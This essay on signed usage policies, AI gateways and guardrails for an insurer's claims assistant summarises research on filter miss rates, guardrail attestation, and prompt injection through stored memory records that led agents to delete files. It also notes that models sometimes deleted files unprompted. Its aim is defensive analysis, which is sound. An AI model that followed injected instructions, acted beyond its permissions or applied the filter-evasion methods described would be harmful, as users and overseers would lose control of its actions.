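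A published flaw shows how this can happen between components. GCVE's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* describes a toolkit for building Model Context Protocol software that accepted "Method" or "METHOD" where the protocol specifies "method". A proxy that looked for the exact name could miss a message that the receiving program then processed. If the insurer's `lookup_claim` server used this toolkit, a signature from the caller wouldn't prevent this, because the caller could also sign a message with the odd spelling. Version 1.3.1 fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) includes a 26 February assessment that lists no exploitation.

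Another disagreement concerns which algorithm to use, since a signed token names its own in the header. Suppose the gateway stores an RSA public key, which isn't secret. An attacker can write a new policy, label it as HMAC and compute the tag with the public key as the shared secret. A verifier that uses the algorithm named in the header will compute the same tag and accept the policy. RFC 8725, the IETF's guidance on JSON Web Tokens, describes this attack and a simpler one in which the header says "none" and the library skips the signature check. The remedy is to set the permitted algorithm in the gateway's configuration and use each key with only that algorithm. Changing algorithms then requires coordinating updates across every gateway.

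### Changes after the check

The manifest permits `model-a`, but that name may be an alias that the provider points to a new version without notice. The gateway would still approve the name, while the insurer's staff received answers from a model that nobody had tested. This can happen even when the router doesn't dishonestly substitute models, as some do. If the provider offers fixed version names, the manifest should use them. The security team then has to sign a new manifest before the provider retires each version.

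The final bytes of a request need checking because later components can change the request, for example when a plug-in adds a web-search tool. Every attempt needs this check, because a retry module might switch to `model-c` when `model-a` times out.

Retries are harder to handle when the policy changes between attempts. Suppose an enforcement point approves a refund just before midnight on 30 September, the connection drops, and the assistant retries after version 7 takes effect. Rechecking the policy stops the second attempt, but the first may still be in transit. *Permission to Retry* (2026) distinguishes a delivery that was approved before revocation and takes effect late from a new delivery accepted after revocation. Even if a lookup finds nothing, the original action may still complete later. The insurer should therefore keep the refund pending until its outcome is certain, which leaves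 some cases for staff to resolve by hand.

The data behind an approval can change as well. A handler might approve a payment just before someone edits the claimant's account number. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) ties each permission to a digest of the action's arguments and to the revision of the resource it affects. If the resource has a newer revision, the dispatcher refuses the action even though nobody revoked the permission. The dispatcher must also carry out actions whose permissions are current, so a system can't meet the requirement by refusing everything.

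Checking the live state takes longer than checking a signature. In the *Sovereign Execution Broker* tests, a query for changes in the target system took 12.1 milliseconds on Kubernetes, a platform for running containers, and 85.3 milliseconds on AWS. Verifying the certificate took less than 0.3 milliseconds on both.

A gateway can save time by caching decisions, but *Faramesh* (2026) accepts a cached decision only while the policy version and the relevant state are unchanged. The cache must also distinguish one caller from another. LiteLLM disclosed a critical flaw in an optional login feature that stored user details under the first 20 characters of each token. Tokens signed with the same algorithm begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge a token that matched another user's entry and take over that user's session. The maintainers now use a digest of the whole token. They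 also fixed a flaw that let any authenticated user change the gateway's running configuration and possibly run code on it, and so disable any policy check.

### When the policy service is down

If the gateway can't reach its policy service, it can fail closed and refuse requests or fail open and forward them unchecked. Failing open lets an attacker bypass the rules by overloading the service. A single check can also fail open. If the `mask_bank_details` filter times out and the gateway skips it, the provider receives the bank details even though the correctly signed policy requires the filter.

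Failing closed avoids this but turns a fault in the policy service into an outage for everyone. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. At 50 requests per second, a gateway with no cached policy would refuse about 1.6 million calls in that time.

A cache helps with short outages, but its lifetime also determines how long withdrawn rules can remain in force. A 300-second cache lets the insurer work through an interruption of up to five minutes, but it also allows as many as 15,000 calls under old rules. The broker with a 5-second cache refused every request once the cache expired, so an interruption of slightly more than five seconds would stop all work. EHV halts after 60 seconds without contact. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker could therefore stop every agent in an area by cutting the area's connection, and recommends backup routes to the service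 that confirms the policy.

The insurer could vary how long its gateway may rely on an old policy according to the harm a call can do. During an outage, the gateway might keep allowing claim summaries under the last valid policy for an hour but refuse refunds and emails immediately. These limits belong in the signed manifest, so that the operator doesn't have to improvise them during the outage. Some risk remains, because the missing update might have withdrawn the model that writes the summaries.

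### A mistake signed in good faith

Suppose someone prepares version 8 by copying version 6, which brings back `issue_refund`, and the security team signs it without noticing. The version is new and the signature is genuine, so none of the rollback checks catch the error. LiteLLM made a similar mistake when it relaxed its publishing rule before the October attack.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, recommend checking a policy change by comparing the decisions the old and new versions produce, because comparing the files line by line may not reveal what the change does. Their method runs saved cases through both versions and lists every action that is newly allowed, newly denied or newly sent for human review. The policy's author can then run the new rules in shadow mode before activating them. In their system, a rule that denies an action always overrides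 one that allows it, and an action that matches no rule goes to a person.

Saved cases reveal only the mistakes they happen to trigger. Suppose version 8 accidentally exempts managers from the token limit, but no manager appears in the saved requests. The comparison would show no change. Formal analysis searches for any possible request $x$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{allow}_8(x) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{allow}_7(x),$$

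meaning that version 8 allows it and version 7 does not. Cedar, an open-source policy language developed at Amazon, restricts what rules can express so that a solver can answer such questions. The solver would find the managers' exemption, but a person would still have to recognise it as a mistake. The insurer would also have to rewrite its Rego rules in Cedar.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their system on 60,000 synthetic cases, and it never allowed an action that it should have blocked or sent for review. They also wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation and asked two people to judge them independently. The two judges agreed on every case. The rule-based systems were more cautious than the judges, and the language model Gemma 4 31B came closer to their decisions. A policy engine can therefore apply its rules consistently and still refuse actions that people consider acceptable.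 To find such refusals, an organisation would need to have people judge some cases without seeing the engine's answer.

### Which failures have happened

The evidence ranges from attacks with real victims to arguments about designs. From best to least documented, the failures rank as follows:

| Failure | Strongest published evidence |
|---|---|
| Stolen signing credentials | The LiteLLM attack in October, which targeted software and not a usage policy |
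| Mistaken rule | The relaxed publishing rule in the same attack |
| Slow revocation | Leon's measurements of Google's live service |
| Two readings of one document | The flaw in the MCP toolkit, with no exploitation listed in February 2026 |
| Rollback | The go-tuf flaw in NVD's database |
| Change after the check | LiteLLM's cache flaw for reused results, and only designs and tests for retries and changed data |
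| Failing open | Arguments and design choices, without a published incident |

The ranking reflects what people publish as well as what happens. A researcher can delete a key and time how long it keeps working, and a software flaw gets a public identifier. But a company whose gateway skipped a filter during an outage may have no record of the affected calls and little reason to disclose the failure. The insurer can check its own gateway by disconnecting the policy service in a test environment and sending a request that the manifest forbids.

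## Why an enforced policy does not ensure correct model behaviour

Suppose the insurer's signing and checking work correctly. The manifest is current, nobody has stolen a key, and a receipt shows that the gateway applied version 7 of the usage policy to a request for a letter. The assistant's letter wrongly tells a claimant that her insurance doesn't cover storm damage. An auditor who concludes from the receipt that the assistant behaved correctly is making several assumptions that the receipt can't support.

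### Six premises

Written out in full, the auditor's argument has six premises:

1. The right author signed the policy.
2. Every call went through the gateway.
3. The gateway evaluated exactly those rules on exactly that request.
4. The rules capture the harm that the author wanted to prevent.
5. The test for each rule gives the right answer.
6. The model acts well within what the rules allow.

The conclusion is that the system behaved correctly. In the case of the letter, the model acted badly without breaking a rule, because the manifest has no rule about describing cover accurately. If rules could prohibit every harm, the model's conduct would affect only the quality of the work.

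| Premise | What cryptography contributes | What else the premise needs |
|---|---|---|
| The right author signed | A signature that ties the policy to a key | A secret key that belongs to the author |
| Every call went through the gateway | Signed records to compare with someone else's | Network rules and control of provider keys |
| The exact rules met the exact request | Digests and attestation | Sound hardware and a review of the source code |
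| The rules capture the harm | Nothing | Knowledge of the work and of what can go wrong |
| Each test is accurate | Nothing | Measurement on examples that people have labelled |
| The model acts well | Nothing | Training, testing and human review |

Strong support for one premise can't make up for weak support for another. If $p_i$ is the probability that premise $i$ holds, then

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{6} (1 - p_i) \;\le\; \Pr[\text{all six hold}] \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

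If a filter catches 83% of the harmful responses that reach it, the chance that all six premises hold for such a response is at most 83%. A longer signing key does not raise this limit.

### Rules that leave something out

Even a mathematical proof of compliance covers only the rules that somebody wrote. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, require an agent to submit each action in a fixed, structured form. A program translates the action into logic, and a solver tests whether the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the safety rules $\Phi$ can all be true together. If

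$$s \wedge a \wedge \Phi$$

has no solution, the system blocks the action.

In one test, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to take data out of a simulated company. When it read a confidential file in the sixth round, the system marked the session as tainted. One rule barred tainted sessions from the public network, so every later attempt to connect produced a contradiction, and the agent eventually stopped trying. In a second test of money transfers, no attack succeeded and the system did not refuse any legitimate transfers. The core calculation averaged 0.44 milliseconds.

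Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier proves that no rule is violated, not that the model behaves safely. This matters because their threat model assumes a hostile model that knows every rule. Such a model would look for an action that nobody thought to forbid. For example, the insurer might block all email after the assistant reads a claim, but leave it free to copy medical details into a shared note that the marketing department can open. The solver finds no contradiction if its description of the state doesn't include shared notes.

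The manifest denies tools by default, so it blocks even those that nobody thought to forbid, but it does not control what the assistant writes using a permitted tool. Wu and colleagues consider their method better suited to a short list of absolute protections than to broad business rules. A rule such as "Never send a claim file outside the company" therefore suits the method much better than "treat claimants fairly".

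### A proof that the filter ran

Rules about what a text means usually depend on a guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who offers an agent online and claims that it uses a particular public guardrail. The developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret, so users can't inspect the system to check the claim.

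Their solution is to put the filter and a small proxy into a public program that runs in an AWS Nitro enclave. The hardware measures this program before it receives the developer's private agent. The agent can reach a model only through the proxy, which applies the filter to inputs, tool calls and answers. The enclave then issues an attestation containing the program's measurement and the digest

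$$d = H(x, r),$$

where $x$ is the user's message and $r$ the response. The user recomputes both values from the public code and the conversation. Because the measurement doesn't cover the private agent, its instructions stay secret.

Jin and colleagues built this for the open-source agent OpenClaw, with GPT-5.1 as the model, and ran it as a Telegram bot. Verification failed in all 10 trials where they altered the guardrail code, all 100 where they changed a byte in the attestation, and all 100 where they edited the response. Since hashes and signatures detect such changes with near certainty, the tests mainly confirm that the software makes the right comparisons.

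Filtering and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. With Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, filtering took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and generating the model's response took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine, mainly because the enclave needs enough memory for the whole program. The difference is only about $130 a month, and it would be smaller for an insurer whose gateway already runs on a larger server.

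The proof also covers less than a user might expect. In the Telegram version, the attestation omits the input $x$, so it shows that a response such as "Yes, that is safe" passed the filter but not which question the response answered. Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the program called it through OpenRouter, a commercial router. The attestation therefore shows that the program requested Llama Guard 3, but the user has to trust OpenRouter to have used that model. A private agent that could run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to text instructions that can't execute.

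Even when everything runs as intended, the filter makes mistakes. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content. If it did equally well on responses alone, then of 1,000 unsafe responses

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.54) = 460$$

would reach users, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it. The filter was also wrong in 41% of the cases it flagged, so the 540 correct alarms would come with about 375 false ones.

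A dishonest developer can make the filter fail more often than these averages suggest. The filter has to be public for users to verify it, so the developer can privately test different wordings against it until one passes. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a valid proof. They warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

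### How much newer filters miss

Several newer filters do much better than Llama Guard 3, which dates from 2024. *RealGuard* (2026) compares filters on five public test sets of harmful and harmless responses. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report results for their own filter, which scores a response as the model writes it and can stop the response midway.

| Filter | Measured by | Harmful responses caught | Missed out of 1,000 |
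|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | *RealGuard* | 53.6% | 464 |
| Llama Guard 4 | *RealGuard* | 52.5% | 475 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | *RealGuard* | 83.0% | 170 |
| RealGuard-8B | *RealGuard* | 83.0% | 170 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | *RealGuard* | 86.3% | 137 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 on WildGuardTest | Lenin and colleagues | 69.9% | 301 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 on Aegis 2.0 | Lenin and colleagues | 92.1% | 79 |

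Llama Guard 3 scored almost the same as it did on ToxicChat, so its low score there was probably not specific to that dataset. Replacing it with one of the better filters would reduce the number of missed responses from 460 to between 137 and 170. Upgrading to Llama Guard 4 would not help, since it missed slightly more than Llama Guard 3.

HaloGuard's error rates differed widely between two tests. On Aegis 2.0 it missed few harmful responses but flagged 27.0% of the safe ones. On WildGuardTest it flagged only 4.9% of safe responses but missed far more harmful ones. If an organisation sends 100,000 responses a day and 100 of them are harmful, the filter would miss 8 and stop about 27,000 safe responses at the Aegis 2.0 rates. At the WildGuardTest rates, it would miss 30 and stop about 4,900. Routine letters should cause fewer false alarms than these tests, which contain many responses on sensitive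 subjects.

A filter that flags more harmless prompts does not necessarily miss fewer harmful ones. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) compares two models as filters for medical questions. A Claude Sonnet classifier missed 0.86% of harmful prompts and flagged 16% of harmless ones, while one based on GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. The test included only 100 harmless prompts, but the gap in false alarms is large enough to show that the second classifier was worse at both.

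Published scores are uncertain. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an earlier version of their filter and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to disagreements about policy. Some of the misses in the table may therefore be correct decisions. However, the team judged its own filter, and it used errors on the same tests to decide what new training data to write.

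A filter can also score fairly well for the wrong reason. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 based its verdicts mostly on the user's question rather than the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They had to train it on many more such pairs to correct this. A gateway using the first version could have blocked a model's refusal because the question sounded dangerous.

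None of these tests covers insurance letters, so the insurer would have to label examples from its own work. Even if a filter caught all 300 harmful examples in such a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. An attacker who can retry also has a better chance of getting a harmful response through. If a filter misses 13.7% of harmful responses, at least one of ten independent rewordings would succeed 77% of the time.

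### A rule in a signed prompt

The insurer can put the rule "open only the claim that the handler selected" in the gateway's code or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before a conversation. If the rule is in the code, the gateway compares the claim number in each tool call with the selected one and withholds any call that doesn't match. If the rule is in the prompt, the model receives it as text. The insurer can sign the prompt, and the gateway can verify that it arrives unaltered, but the signature doesn't make the model obey the rule.

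Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested how models handle conflicting instructions. The agents managed files and had a tool that deletes everything in a directory. In one experiment, the system prompt gave them read-only access and explicitly banned deletion, but a record in the agent's stored memory contained an instruction to delete the files. The agents called the deletion tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials across 15 models. Signing the prompt wouldn't have helped, because the ban had already reached the models intact.

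Results varied widely around the average. Leong classed 14 of the 15 models as resistant, while GPT-4.1-mini called the tool at least half the time on 12 of the 50 attack prompts. Behaviour also varied under a single model name. In another experiment with one type of system prompt and one type of attack, GPT-4.1 called the tool in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another. An insurer could therefore sign a prompt, test it successfully and later get different behaviour even if neither the prompt nor the model's name had changed.

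The wording of an attack also affects whether the model follows it. Under a looser system prompt that didn't ban deletion, GPT-5.5 never followed instructions in a record with alarming labels such as "OVERRIDE", but it followed a polite maintenance notice in 80.7% of trials. A defence that works on obvious attacks may have learned to recognise their style.

Rules in the prompt are still worth having. Leong found that the failures largely disappeared under restrictive prompts, and a prompt can include instructions that code can't check, such as to use a considerate tone. The insurer should also put any rule that must be enforced in the gateway or the tool's server. Leong describes a design that uses both, in which a signed, expiring token in the prompt specifies which risky actions the model may take. The model can ignore that text, so a separate program checks for a valid token before running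 the tool and can refuse the call.

### When the deputy holds a valid token

Malicious text that misleads a confused deputy can carry a valid signature. If an insurer's mailroom signs each scanned letter before adding it to a claim file, it will also sign a letter that contains a hidden instruction. The signature correctly shows where the scan came from. It doesn't give the claimant authority to instruct the model, but the model may follow the instruction anyway.

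Leong measured this in a sandbox with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gate checked a message authentication code on each memory record before the model could read it. A second check allowed a deletion only if the system had issued a token for that directory. The model never saw the token, so it couldn't copy or alter it.

| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | The gate refused every record |
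| Genuine record with a malicious instruction, no token | 150 | The gate refused all 123 attempted deletions |
| The same with a token, target outside its scope | 108 | The gate refused all 83 deletions aimed outside the scope |
| The same with a token, target inside its scope | 42 | The agent deleted files in 31 trials |
| Legitimate deletion inside the scope | 150 | The agent deleted files in 120 trials |
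| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | The gate refused unrequested deletions in 3 trials |

In all 1,350 trials, the agents deleted nothing outside a token's scope. But when the malicious instruction named a target inside the scope, they carried it out 74% of the time, close to the 80% for legitimate deletions. The gate treats both requests alike because both are for the same permitted action. When Leong allowed the models longer outputs, both rates rose, to 86% (36 of 42) for malicious deletions and 96% (144 of 150) for legitimate ones.

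In 34 of the attempts in the boundary tests, the path appeared to lie inside the permitted directory but contained a link to somewhere else. Checking only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. The gate refused them because it followed the link before checking the path.

The 750 refusals are weaker evidence than they appear, because the checks are deterministic. Repeating them shows that the code works on those inputs, not that it resists an attacker who adapts. The 83 attempts to delete files outside the scope came from only 16 malicious texts and three models. In a separate test, the gate accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because it treated the record's negative age as fresh. Leong fixed this flaw, which only someone with the signing key could have exploited.

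Leong is the only author and has released no code or data, so nobody else can rerun the tests. The October version corrects the first version, including its false statements that Leong had released the code and notified the vendors. These problems matter less for the result on deletions inside the scope than for the other results. The 74% is a rough estimate because it comes from 42 trials, but even a few such deletions would show that a valid token doesn't make a request legitimate.

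### What enforcement outside the model guarantees

The strongest case for external enforcement is that it limits the damage without relying on the model at all. Let $A(P)$ be the set of actions that policy $P$ permits and $h(a)$ the harm that action $a$ can do. If every action passes a correctly working check, then the harm from any one action is at most

$$H(P) = \max_{a \in A(P)} h(a).$$

The limit stays the same whether the provider changes the model, an attacker finds a new wording, or the model makes a mistake without any attack. In three of Leong's harmless trials, a model tried to delete files nobody had asked it to delete, and the gate stopped it as it stopped the attacks.

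A filter does not cap the worst case, because it may catch 86% of harmful responses and still miss the worst one. Permissions set that cap, and filters and training make harmful behaviour less frequent within it, so an insurer has reason to use all three.

The limit is most useful when the insurer can count the harm. For example, if the gateway reserves tokens before each call, the daily budget of 500,000 tokens restricts a misled assistant to at most 147 claim summaries a day, at 3,400 tokens each. The limit is much less useful for free text. The manifest permits any letter of up to 2,000 tokens, and one such letter could still cause a claimant to give up a large, valid claim.

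A policy can also stop every attack in a test by refusing useful work. In a separate test, Leong blocked risky requests based on their source. The success rate of attacks fell from 18.5% to zero, but the full set of restrictions also blocked every legitimate request from a user or a tool for a privileged action, which a count of successful attacks would not show.

### Narrower permissions for the claims assistant

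The insurer can reduce $H(P)$ by permitting less, but each restriction takes some work away from the assistant. Suppose the insurer has 40,000 open claims, 60 per handler, and the assistant does 1,000 tasks a day. In 50 of those tasks, the handler needs a colleague's claim, for instance when both drivers in an accident are customers. In another 200, the handler needs to compare the current claim with another of their own. If the policy forbids access to the other claim, a supervisor has to approve it, which takes three minutes.

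| The assistant may open | Claims that a hidden instruction can reach | Supervisors' time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Any open claim | 40,000 | None |
| The handler's own claims | 60 | 2.5 hours |
| Only the selected claim | 1 | 12.5 hours |

The first restriction is clearly worthwhile, because it puts more than 99.8% of the claims out of reach and takes 2.5 hours of work. The second protects the other 59 claims but takes another ten hours a day. A supervisor who has to approve 250 requests may also start approving them without reading them, which would let the hidden instruction through with the supervisor's signature. The insurer might reserve the stricter rule for claims with medical reports and let handlers compare ordinary car repairs freely.

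These limits work only if the claims system sends the handler's selected claim to the enforcement point. If the model supplies the selection instead, an injected instruction can change both the selection and the request. The server behind `lookup_claim` also has to apply the limit itself.

The insurer can also restrict letters to the claimant's address on file. Handlers would then have to write to repair shops and hospitals themselves, or ask someone to add those addresses first. Fixed templates would also limit a letter's contents, but they would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

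The letter about storm damage would pass under every row of the table because it concerns the selected claim and goes to the right person. To catch it, a handler who knows the policy terms has to read it before it goes out. If reading and checking the letter takes four minutes and writing it from scratch takes ten, the assistant still saves six minutes.
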